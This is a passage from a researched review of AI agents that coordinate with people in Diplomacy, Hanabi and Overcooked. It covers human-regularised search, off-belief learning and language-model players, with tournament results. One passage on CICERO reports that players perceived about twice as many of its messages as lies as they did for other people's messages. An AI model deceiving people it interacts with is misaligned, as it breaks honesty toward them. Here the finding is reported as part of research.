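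$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V(s) + \alpha\Big(r(s) + \gamma \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\, V(f(s,a))\Big).$$

$\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $r(s)$ is any reward received in that position. The proposal network learns to predict $\sigma$, which makes it more likely to propose equilibrium orders as candidates next time. DORA then plays mostly according to $\sigma$ and repeats the process in the new position.

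A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible actions, and the agent can't learn a good one that its network never proposes. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position where France is winning unless Austria finds one of exactly two actions, which random sampling would find about once in a million tries. DORA therefore takes actions already in the equilibrium and changes the orders for units around one place on the map. If a changed action does better against the equilibrium, DORA adds it to the candidates and recomputes the equilibrium. This is a form of the double oracle method, and DORA stands for Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration.

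The researchers first tested DORA in France vs. Austria, a popular variant with the same map and rules. The variant is a two-player zero-sum game, so the theory supports self-play here. Top players of the variant could practise freely against DORA before playing 26 official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, usually the harder side. Its overall average, corrected for luck, was 78%.

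DORA was still far from an exact equilibrium. An agent that the researchers trained specifically to beat it won 90.5% of games. The top human players evidently did not find the weaknesses this agent exploited, even with unlimited practice.

### One agent among six

The researchers then trained DORA for the full seven-player game and tested it by placing one agent among six copies of another. They compared it with SearchBot and Paquette and colleagues' imitation agent, DipNet, which were both based on human games. They also trained a new agent with DORA's method of value learning, but started from networks trained on human games. The original human-trained network kept proposing the orders throughout the new agent's training games. This agent is HumanDNVI-NPU in the paper and "human start" in the table. The table shows the lone agent's average score, so 14.3% means it did as well as the other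 six did on average.

| Lone agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-start agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human start | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

If agents differed only in strength, the stronger of any two would score above 14.3% as the lone agent among copies of the other, and the weaker would score below it. This holds for SearchBot, which scored 0.5% among human-start agents, and the human-start agent, which scored 36.3% among SearchBots. But SearchBot and DORA both scored below 14.3% against each other, with DORA at 11.0% among SearchBots and SearchBot at 1.1% among DORAs. DORA and the human-start agent each scored far below 14.3% when alone among copies of the other.

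Incompatible equilibria would explain this. Six DORAs follow the same conventions, so when one supports an attack, another is likely to be making it. A lone SearchBot among them offers support that the others don't use and attacks without the support it needs. A lone DORA has the same problem, though its tactical strength may make up for part of the loss.

The clearest evidence comes from two DORAs trained from different random starting points. The first scored 7.5% when it played alone among six copies of the second, and the second scored 3.2% among six copies of the first. Both runs used the same method, so a difference in strength is unlikely to explain why each did badly among copies of the other. This test is the Diplomacy version of cross-play, and the result resembles what Hu and colleagues found in Hanabi.

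As in Overcooked, though, some of the loss may come from unfamiliar positions. Hu and colleagues counted how agents responded to particular hints, but Bakhtin and colleagues did not do the same for orders, so the scores alone don't show how much of the loss comes from mismatched expectations.

The table also affects how to interpret SearchBot's success against the two champions. One person played among six identical agents, the arrangement that gives the majority an advantage. Their 5.7% is good evidence that they couldn't exploit six SearchBots, but weaker evidence of how they would do against a single one.

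### What starting from human games changed

The human-start agent averaged 36.3% among six SearchBots, compared with DORA's 11.0%. A better network does not explain this result, because a SearchBot retrained with a newer network design scored 13.9% among six of the originals, which is about average. Starting from human games therefore seems to have led the same kind of learning to an equilibrium that works much better with human-like players.

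But starting from human play did not keep the agent close to it. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) measured how often each agent's most likely order matched the one a person had given. DORA matched 29.1% of orders and the human-start agent matched 37.8%, and the paper describes both results as poor. Self-play training can move an agent away from its initial habits because it rewards whatever works with copies of the agent.

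The researchers had limited this drift by continuing to use the original human-trained proposals and by stopping training early. These measures restrict the agent only indirectly and give it no incentive to pick the human choice when two choices are equally good.

### piKL: a cost for departing from human play

Jacob and colleagues add such a reason to the search itself. Their method, piKL, takes a policy $\tau$ learned by imitating people and has each player maximise

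$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i) = \sum_a \pi_i(a) \log \frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}.$$

The first part is the ordinary expected reward. The second is a penalty that grows as the player's policy departs from human behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If $\lambda$ is very large, the player imitates people. If it is zero, the player ignores $\tau$ and searches for an ordinary equilibrium.

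The search runs in rounds, like regret matching. If $Q(a)$ is the average reward that action $a$ would have earned in the rounds so far, the player's next policy is

$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\left\{\frac{Q(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)}{\kappa + \lambda}\right\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a temperature that adds randomness and shrinks as the search goes on. When it reaches zero, the formula becomes

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

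Suppose a player has two options, worth 1.0 and 0.8, and people choose the better one only 10% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the weights are $0.1 \times e^{1.0} \approx 0.27$ and $0.9 \times e^{0.8} \approx 2.00$, so the player chooses the better option about 12% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the difference in value counts for much more, and the player chooses the better option about 86% of the time. The two options are equally likely when $\lambda$ is about 0.09.

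Now suppose both options are worth 1.0. The exponential factors cancel, so for any $\lambda$ above zero the player chooses them 10% and 90% of the time, as people do. This makes the method useful for conventions. Reward alone gives no reason to prefer one of two equally workable arrangements, so the player follows the human frequencies. In the Belgium example, if people in that position nearly always have France attack and Germany support, both players in the search start out favouring those orders. Each then earns more by matching the other, which strengthens the human convention.

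Jacob and colleagues also prove that in a two-player zero-sum game, piKL's average policies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game. The error shrinks in proportion to $\lambda$, so a small $\lambda$ keeps these policies close to equilibrium in theory. They also prove an upper bound on the distance from human play that is inversely proportional to $\lambda$.

In 226 games of no-press Diplomacy, the method with $\lambda = 0.1$ predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy. Playing against six copies of that policy, it scored 1.4 times as much as the policy itself. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it slightly outscored search without the penalty and predicted people better. In a mixed pool of eight agents, it scored 32.9%, slightly more than the 31.3% of the best unpenalised search. Most of the strength in that test therefore came from the search, and the penalty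 mainly made the play more human.

The same paper applies human-regularised search to Hanabi, chess and Go. In chess, adding search to a model of strong amateur players raised its accuracy in predicting their moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. People plan ahead, so a pure imitation model can miss some of what they do. Search did not clearly improve prediction in Diplomacy, but an imitation policy may still blunder there in situations where a person would stop and think.

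### DiL-piKL: allowing for different kinds of player

With a single $\lambda$, piKL models every player as equally attached to habit. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single value with a distribution, in a method called distributional lambda piKL, or DiL-piKL. In each round of the search, every player draws a $\lambda$ at random from the distribution and uses the piKL formula with that value. We can think of each value as a type of player, and the distribution as the agent's uncertainty about which type it is facing.

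On most turns the agent draws $\lambda$ from 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 with equal probability. Suppose people choose the better of two options 10% of the time, but this time the options differ in value by only 0.01, or one percentage point of the final score. A player with $\lambda = 0.1$ would choose the better option 11% of the time, and one with $\lambda = 0.01$ would choose it 23% of the time. The other two types would choose it almost always. Averaged over the four types, the agent expects the better option about 59% of the time, so it prepares for players who act from habit and for players who calculate.

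When the agent chooses its own move, however, it uses only the lowest value, 0.0001, because with a high $\lambda$ it would copy human mistakes as well as human conventions. It models the other players with a range that includes high values, because with a low $\lambda$ alone it would expect them to find the best move every time, even when that move was unusual. This combination brings its play close to a best response to people who are partly guided by habit.

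The other players don't know that the agent is doing this, so during the search they treat it as another random draw from the same population. The agent selects its own low-$\lambda$ move only after the search has predicted how they would behave.

This is close to the idea behind Carroll and colleagues' PPO_BC, which learned a best response to a model trained to imitate human Overcooked players. But a pure best response to an imitation model can rely on that model's blunders. In DiL-piKL, the modelled players also respond to rewards, so they are less likely to make a terrible move just because the imitation network gives it some probability.

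Bakhtin and colleagues then replaced regret matching in DORA's training loop with DiL-piKL, using the same human policy $\tau$ as an anchor throughout. The value network therefore learned what a position is worth when strong but human-like players continue from it. They trained two agents, Diplodocus-Low with player types at $\lambda = 0.0001$ and $0.1$, and Diplodocus-High with types at $0.01$ and $0.1$. Both used the same search when they played.

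### The Diplodocus tournament

The researchers organised 200 games with 62 people, ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The players knew an agent was present but not which player it was. They received an hourly wage instead of prizes, to discourage collusion.

Four agents played 50 games each: the two versions of Diplodocus, a retrained DORA, and BRBot, which had learned an approximate best response to the imitation policy. The table gives their average scores with people, along with scores from a separate test in which the researchers filled each game at random from a pool of agents. It also includes two unregularised agents that did not play in the tournament.

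| Agent | How it trained | Score in the pool of agents | Score with people | Elo rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with human regularisation | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with human regularisation | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to imitation | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DNVI-NPU | Human start, fixed proposals | 20% | – | – |
| DNVI | Human start, no restriction | 15% | – | – |
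| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The Diplodocus agents had the two highest average scores among the 48 participants, human or AI, who played more than two games. Two people had higher averages but played only one or two games. In the Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opponents and for which power a participant played, Diplodocus-High came first and Diplodocus-Low third among the 43 participants with at least five games. The person in second place averaged 25% over 13 games.

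The standard errors for Diplodocus and BRBot are 4 percentage points each, so a difference of 3 or 4 points between them could easily be chance. Bakhtin and colleagues say that the results do not prove Diplodocus better than the best people. The contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so tournament games too early.

The difference between Diplodocus and DORA is larger, at 13 to 14 points, and probably isn't chance. DORA, the self-play agent, averaged 13%, close to what an average participant would get, so its superhuman skill in the two-player variant didn't carry over. The two agents used the same network design, but Diplodocus had access to human games during training, so the tournament does not separate the effect of regularisation from the effect of human data.

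The pool test comes closer to doing so. DNVI began with the same human-trained networks but was free to move away from human play, and it scored 15%, only 2 points more than DORA. Keeping the human proposals fixed during training raised this to 20%, and the continuous penalty for departing from human play raised it to 28% or 29%. As training went on, DORA and DNVI became worse at predicting human orders, while Diplodocus-High stayed accurate and its score rose. However, the pool may have suited Diplodocus unusually well, because five of its eight baseline agents also used DiL-piKL.

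Three Diplomacy experts also reviewed games by all four agents without knowing which was which. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which. One called Diplodocus-Low's play "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". The experts reviewed different games, which may explain some of the disagreement.

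The experts' comments on the other two agents fit the theory better. One expert wrote that DORA tried to cooperate but misjudged what people were likely to do, and repeatedly expected Russia not to attack. Another noticed that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they might turn against it. BRBot offered support to almost everyone, and one expert pointed out that this gave the other players no way to tell whom it would actually help.

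### CICERO and the role of cooperation

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) extended this approach to the full game, in which players negotiate in private messages. Its agent, CICERO, plans orders for itself and the player it is writing to, using equilibrium search regularised towards human play. A language model trained on messages from 40,408 games then writes a message that fits the plan. For example, if the search finds that both players would gain from a French attack on Belgium, CICERO can ask the other player to support it.

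Meta, which developed the agent, reports that CICERO played 40 league games against 82 people, scored more than twice its opponents' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. The players did not know during these games that they were playing with an agent. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* explains that this was because some people in an earlier no-press experiment had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it.

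In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) examined how much CICERO's messages contributed. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of CICERO in the remaining seats. A copy of CICERO won 20 of the games, but CICERO held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if every seat had an equal chance. For each of the seven powers, CICERO also finished with more supply centres on average than people playing that power.

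CICERO was less persuasive than human players. People entered their planned orders before each round of negotiation, and the researchers counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient followed it and had not already planned to. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while CICERO succeeded in 10.9%. By the end of a game, people could usually tell which players were CICERO, though they knew from the start that it was taking part. They thought 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. However, by the researchers' automatic measure, CICERO broke its commitments less often than people did.

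In each of 180 further games between copies of CICERO, three copies could send messages and four could not. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO wins mainly through strategy. These games may understate the value of talking to people, because copies that plan the same way already have similar expectations and need fewer messages to coordinate.

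These measures also cover only cooperation through messages. A player can help a rival without messages by supporting its attack, as Diplodocus had to. CICERO's search also uses predictions of human-like orders, so some of what Wongkamjan and colleagues count as strategy may be skill at coordinating with people through moves.

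## Hanabi agents built from human games and human language

In Diplomacy, agents that stayed close to human play did far better with people than an agent trained only by self-play. How much human games add in Hanabi is less clear, because off-belief learning already produces agents that coordinate well with separately trained copies and share at least one convention with people. Fukushima and colleagues found that when people in human pairs played a card, the safest card in their hand, judged by the literal hints and visible cards, would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the cards they chose failed 5.3% of the time. The difference suggests that these players understood more from hints than their literal content, and recorded games are one way for an agent to learn those extra meanings.

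### A better model of human players

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with about 240,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. A network trained to imitate the players averaged 19.72 points when paired with a copy of itself. The simplest way to use such a network is to train a best response to it, as Carroll and colleagues did in Overcooked. Hu and colleagues trained an agent this way as their baseline and called it BR-BC.

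The researchers expected BR-BC to have two weaknesses. First, a clone often fails to match the strongest players it learned from, so the agent gets little practice with good partners. Second, the clone reacts arbitrarily to moves that people rarely make. If an odd hint happens to make the clone play the right card, the agent will learn to give that hint, which would only confuse a person. BR-BC scored 23.19 with the clone, which the researchers thought was high enough, for such a weak partner, to suggest that it was exploiting the clone's flaws.

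Their own agent, piKL3, applies the idea behind piKL, which weighs expected reward against departure from human play, at three stages, starting with the human model. The researchers let the clone search before each move and gave each simulated player a different weight $\lambda$ on staying close to human play. Players with a lower $\lambda$ put more emphasis on scoring points. Generating 250,000 games this way took 500 graphics processors 42 hours. A new network trained to imitate these games scored between 21.8 and 22.7 when paired with a copy of itself, depending on which $\lambda$ it was imitating.

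They then trained a best response to this stronger model, again with a preference for human moves. If $Q(\tau, a)$ is the score the agent expects from action $a$ after history $\tau$, and $\pi_{BC}$ is the original clone, the agent chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \big[\,Q(\tau, a) + \lambda \log \pi_{BC}(a \mid \tau)\,\big],$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$. Suppose people give one hint 60% of the time in some position and another hint 1% of the time. The agent gives the rare hint only if it expects that hint to earn at least $0.1 \times \ln 60 \approx 0.41$ points more. An odd hint that gets slightly more out of the simulated partner is therefore no longer worth giving.

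The agent also searches before each move in real games. It simulates 5,000 continuations, assuming its partner plays like the human model, and usually departs from its trained policy only if another move looks clearly better. This protects it in unfamiliar positions, where the network's first choice may be terrible but a few simulated moves can reveal the mistake.

### Tests with experts and with players of mixed skill

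For their first test, Hu and colleagues recruited 56 players of all skill levels through forums, social media and Hanabi chat groups. Each played three games in random order: one with piKL3, one with BR-BC and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Nobody could chat, everyone had a random username, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed would not reveal that they were AI. A third error reduced the score to zero. The table shows average scores with standard errors.

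| Players | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperforms human experts as a partner for a mixed group of strangers. Its lead over the experts is 2.6 points, or about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two averages as independent, so it could be due to chance. The half-point difference between piKL3 and BR-BC is well within the noise.

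The experts did very well with each other, probably because they share a few well-known sets of conventions, but these conventions may have hurt them with beginners. A hint that relies on a convention the partner has never learned causes the same trouble whether an expert or a self-play agent gives it. The agents had learned from a website with a wider mix of players and relatively few experts, which may explain why they did better with less experienced partners.

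The second test compared the two agents when they played with experts. Each expert alternated between piKL3 and BR-BC for up to 20 games, knew which agent was playing, and earned $0.60 per point. The experts averaged 22.23 ± 0.52 points with piKL3 over 113 games and 21.21 ± 0.59 with BR-BC over 111. They reached the perfect score of 25 in 31.9% of games with piKL3 and 22.5% with BR-BC. Neither difference is significant at the 5% level (p = .097 for the average score and p = .058 for perfect games).

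So the ordinary best response to a clone was already a good partner, and the extra components may have raised scores with experts by about a point. Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test the three stages separately, so the source of that gain is unclear. Experts also scored about four points more with BR-BC in this test than in the single games. They may have learned its habits, although the two groups of experts were not necessarily the same people.

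### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Hu and colleagues' recordings were private, so other researchers could not compare methods on the same data. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sets up a public test in which agents play with human proxies and may learn from only a small number of human games.

The researchers built the proxies from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, whose players follow a published collection of techniques called the H-Group conventions. They first trained clones to imitate the players, then improved the clones by self-play with a penalty for departing from the original clones' choices. After this second step, the proxies lost all three lives much less often when playing with their own copies. In the two-player game, the rate fell from 11% and 18% for the two clones to 0.1% or less.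 In the three-player game, it fell from 76% and 66% to below 0.4%.

To check that the proxies still played like people, the researchers tested them on human games kept out of the training data. The two-player proxies' most likely action matched the person's 63% of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points less than the clones they came from. The three-player proxies matched 43% and 44% of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did and knew a similar amount about the cards they played. But these checks provide little evidence about particular conventions, and the researchers did not pair the proxies with people.

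Anyone can download 3,079 of the human games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. The proxies stay on the researchers' server, so nobody can train an agent against them. A participant registers an evaluation and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games. The average and median scores go on a public leaderboard. In an optional second part, agents predict people's moves in games that the researchers keep private.

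### What human games add to the scores

The table shows the first results, with medians in brackets. The medians are useful because a game lost on a third error scores zero, so an agent can coordinate well in most games and still have a low average.

| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 (22) | – |
| Best response to a clone | Public games | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
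| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Clone improved by regularised self-play | Public games | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| Clone alone | Public games | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
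| Best response to a clone | Full dataset | 22.59 (23) | 18.80 (19) |

With two players, off-belief learning used no human data but beat every method that used the public games. The researchers had no trained three-player version, so it's unclear whether this advantage extends beyond two players. Other methods that don't use human games did worse. Other-play had a median of 19 with two players, but enough games ended in zero to pull its average down to 13.91. Fictitious Co-Play scored about the same. The researchers gave it 144 partners, more than Strouse and colleagues used in Overcooked, but trained only one such agent.

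More data improved the best response to a clone. Using all the two-player recordings instead of only the public ones, about 54 times as many games, raised its score from 19.41 to 22.59. With three players, about 38 times as many games raised it from 11.89 to 18.80. These gains may be somewhat inflated because the full dataset was also used to build the proxies. A clone can be a useful training partner even when it plays poorly, since the clone of the public two-player games averaged only 2.12 when it played with the proxies itself. None of those public games scored below 13, so the clone had no examples of a team losing all its lives.

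With the full dataset, the best response to a clone scored only about 1.5 points more than off-belief learning. Hu and colleagues' work suggests a much bigger benefit from human games. BR-BC scored about 23 with its clone, while earlier methods without human games had scored around 16 with a similar one, but BR-BC had trained with exactly that clone. The challenge's proxies also had extra training that made them more robust, so they may be easier partners for an agent that plays differently from them.

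Testing with the proxies may also favour off-belief learning. If the proxies, like the cloned models in Fukushima and Puphal's study, have lost human conventions such as the finesse, misreading a finesse will not lower an agent's score in this test. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Dizdarević and colleagues paired an off-belief agent with people, so the benefit of human games over off-belief learning with real partners is still unknown.

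### Language models as Hanabi players

Language models learn from human text, which might teach them something about how people cooperate even if they never train on Hanabi games. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports that GPT-4 played badly when given the position and the legal moves as text. The later o3-mini, which generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers, did much better.

DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, had mixed results in the challenge. A description of the H-Group conventions raised its two-player score from 5.43 to 9.91, but its median score was zero with or without the description. With three players, it scored higher than the agents that used the public games, leading the next agent by about half a point. That lead is too small to mean much, because Dizdarević and colleagues ran only 100 games per setting.

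Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in teams of two to five. Each team consisted of copies of one model and played ten games per team size. The researchers used three kinds of prompt, named after characters in the Sherlock Holmes stories:

- Watson gives the basic position and what each player has learned directly from hints.
- Sherlock adds a list of what each card could still be, general strategy advice and an instruction to work out probabilities step by step.
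- Mycroft leaves the deductions to the model, which keeps notes from one turn to the next.

All play was among AIs, and teams kept their points after a third error, so the scores are not comparable with the challenge's.

Reasoning models generally averaged above 13 points even with the Watson prompt, while other models stayed below 10. The best reasoning models averaged between 15 and 18. With Sherlock, Grok-3-mini reached 18.0 in three-player games and 17.4 in four-player games. Sherlock's extra help lowered the scores of all but one non-reasoning model. When models had to track the cards themselves, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower than with Sherlock, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 3.7 lower. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

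Results in these tests depend heavily on prompts and scoring. Ramesh and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 points in two-player games with a simple prompt, compared with 6 on an earlier benchmark.

### Mixed teams of language models

Ramesh and colleagues also put different models on the same team, using the Mycroft prompt. Teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams of o4-minis with one Grok-3-mini scored between the two. In five-player games, the single Grok-3-mini took only a fifth of the turns but still added about 1.7 points. The researchers contrast this with reinforcement-learning agents, which often do much worse with each other than with copies of themselves, as the SAD agents did.

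This is encouraging for language models as partners, but the researchers call the evidence preliminary, and it comes from one pair of models. The contrast also applies mainly to ordinary self-play, not off-belief learning.

The models may have had few conventions to disagree about. A team that scores 11 or 15 could be relying on the literal content of hints, like level-1 off-belief agents but less accurately. A stronger player would then help without sharing conventions with its teammates. When a task requires an arbitrary choice, language models can make conflicting choices, as they did in Hayler and colleagues' guessing game.

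Further training can make a small model much better at the game. Ramesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 examples from o3's games. Another language model had rated the possible moves in these examples. With the Sherlock prompt, the trained model's average score rose by 7.5 points, to within about 3 points of o4-mini's. Because it learned from AI play and AI judgements, its gain in skill does not necessarily make it easier for a person to play with.

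### Delay in real-time play

Hanabi players take turns, so a slow partner only delays the game, whereas in real-time Overcooked play continues while a partner thinks. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which each timestep lasts a quarter of a second, so a model that takes five seconds to answer is responding to the kitchen as it was 20 timesteps earlier.

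The researchers first had one language model at a time control a cook working alone. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters were fast but rarely did anything useful, while larger models chose better actions but too late. Reasoning models took so long that they did worse than many of the smaller models. A simple hand-written controller, which moves between fixed states such as preparing food and serving it, did better than all of the models.

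Their solution, DPT-Agent, keeps such a controller running all the time so that the cook never stops to think. In the background, a language model studies the game so far, describes the partner's habits and plans, and writes short pieces of code that change the controller's rules. If it concludes that the partner is preparing all the lettuce, for example, it can tell the controller to concentrate on the beef. With rule-based partners, this raised the score of o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting from −43 under an existing method, ReAct, to 55. (Missed orders cost points, so a slow agent can finish below zero.)

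For the test with people, Zhang and colleagues recruited 71 university students and kept the data from 68. Each student played in one of two kitchens, completing two 500-timestep games with each of four agents, in random order. All four agents used GPT-4o-mini, a fairly fast model, and a hand-written controller. They differed in how the language model reviewed the game and guided the controller.

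| Agent | New Counter Circuit | New Asymmetric Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 99.0 ± 9.9 | 115.0 ± 9.3 |
| Reflexion | 97.8 ± 7.2 | 119.7 ± 10.5 |
| DPT-Agent without partner inference | 103.2 ± 7.1 | 152.0 ± 8.1 |
| DPT-Agent | 111.5 ± 5.4 | 160.6 ± 8.0 |

The full agent had the highest average score in both kitchens and clearly outscored ReAct and Reflexion in the second. Zhang and colleagues also call the gain from inferring the partner's habits significant, but it is only 8 or 9 points, about the size of the standard errors. In the second kitchen, people ranked the version without this step higher for both cooperation and preference as a partner. Zhang and colleagues did not pair people with the controller alone or with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, so their results do not show how much the language model contributed or whether DPT-Agent is a better partner than the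 population-trained agents.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DPMT*, divide the work between two language models. A large model infers what the partner knows, prefers and intends, and a smaller one uses this to choose the next task quickly. In five runs on each of three maps, the team averaged 121, 101 and 104 points, compared with 44, 23 and 9 when the agent made no inferences about its partner. But the human player followed a fixed strategy, as instructed, so the result shows that the agent can work with a steady partner but provides little evidence about people who change their play in response.

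Another option is to do all the slow reasoning before the game. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a program of if-then rules. One part of the program predicts the partner's next move, and another chooses a response. The program plays practice games, then the language model reads a record of what went wrong and revises the faulty rules. The new version replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well. The finished program runs without the language model, which cuts the delay during play by 97.1%.

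With simulated partners in Counter Circuit, this agent averaged 118 points in one starting position and 116 in the other. ProAgent, which consults a language model during play, averaged 108 and 106, while a Fictitious Co-Play agent averaged 43 and 38. In Forced Coordination, this agent averaged 63 and 36, and other agents did slightly or clearly better. The program can respond to its partner only in ways that its rules cover, so it cannot work out a new response during the game if a person does something that the language model did not foresee and that never came up in practice.

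## Measuring coordination: stand-ins for people, scores and players' judgements

Collecting games with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often judge an agent by its score when paired with a copy of itself, other agents or a human proxy. When they test with people, they often use the score to measure how good a partner the agent is. Each of these substitutions relies on an assumption that has failed in at least one experiment.

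### From self-play scores to scores with people

An agent's self-play score predicts how well it plays with other agents only if it and its copies succeed in ways that an unfamiliar partner could follow. The prediction failed most clearly for Hanabi agents trained with SAD, which scored almost perfectly with their own copies but very low with each other.

Using cross-play to predict how well an agent will play with people assumes that people and other agents find the same behaviour hard to understand. A self-play agent that averaged about 21 points with closely related agents averaged only 9 with members of a board game club. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), by Siu, Peña and colleagues, collected published scores for many agents. By contrast, the hand-written agent Intentional did better with people, averaging 12.6 points with a copy of itself,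 13.8 with other agents and 15.0 with people. These averages come from different experiments, but they show that an agent can be a mediocre partner for its own copy and a comparatively good one for people. Simmons and colleagues note that researchers rarely check whether cross-play ranks agents in the same order as games with people do.

A human proxy should be a closer substitute for people, provided it reacts to an agent as they would. Dizdarević and colleagues checked their proxies against recorded games between humans. An agent with unusual habits can create positions that never occur in those recordings, and the proxies' behaviour in such positions has not been checked.

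In Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked study, the agents ranked in the same order with people as with the proxy, though the differences between them were smaller with people. The order changed in *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026), which tested four population-trained agents in the Counter Circuit kitchen. COLE tied for the lowest score with a proxy, at 100 points, but had the highest average with students, at 76 points compared with 23 to 50 for the others. The paper's text and table differ on which agent did best with the proxy, but COLE trails in both.

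### Similar scores, different preferences

Even a score with people is an incomplete measure, because people may dislike a partner they score well with. In 2021, Siu and colleagues asked 29 people to play Hanabi with an other-play agent and with SmartBot, a rule-based agent. The researchers expected people to score higher with the other-play agent and to prefer it, because its training method was designed for unfamiliar partners.

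After a practice game, each participant played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. The researchers balanced the order of the agents across participants. Participants answered questions after every game and compared the two agents at the end.

Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = .709), but with so few people, this doesn't prove that the agents were equally good partners. The decks varied, and one person's totals with the two agents differed by 57 points. Scores also rose between the first set of games and the second (p = .009), probably because people were learning.

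The preferences were much clearer. People favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions, including which agent they trusted more, understood better and would rather play with. They were split on the eighth, about mental workload. Comments suggested that the other-play agent often demanded little effort because people had given up on working with it. One person complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

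The three people who did best with the other-play agent each reached 24 points out of 25 with it, yet all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had totalled 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 people who considered themselves experienced rated the other-play agent much lower than the other ten did, but the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which doesn't help when a partner's moves follow no pattern they know. This fits the evidence that experienced players share conventions the agents lack.

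The study did not include an ordinary self-play agent. People might have liked one even less, since other-play removes some private conventions. Because the study tested only one learned agent, its result could not show whether people dislike learned agents in general or just this one.

### Which measurements predict people's ratings

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents with 241 people. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, again without knowing which agents they were. The researchers excluded the first game with each agent from the analysis. They summed each person's answers to six questions about teamwork, trust, understanding and predictability into a teamwork rating for each agent.

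Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, above SmartBot. They also scored higher with people than the other-play agent did, as Hu and colleagues had predicted when they introduced off-belief learning. People can therefore prefer a learned agent to a rule-based one, even if the learned agent has trained without human games, so the preference for SmartBot found in 2021 was not simply a preference for rule-based agents.

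The larger study also found similar ratings for SmartBot and the other-play agent. The paper presents this as agreement with the 2021 study, although people in that study strongly preferred SmartBot when they compared the two directly. The players' level of experience may explain the difference. Only 93 of the 241 people in the larger study rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or higher, and the less experienced players in 2021 had also rated the two agents about equally after each game.

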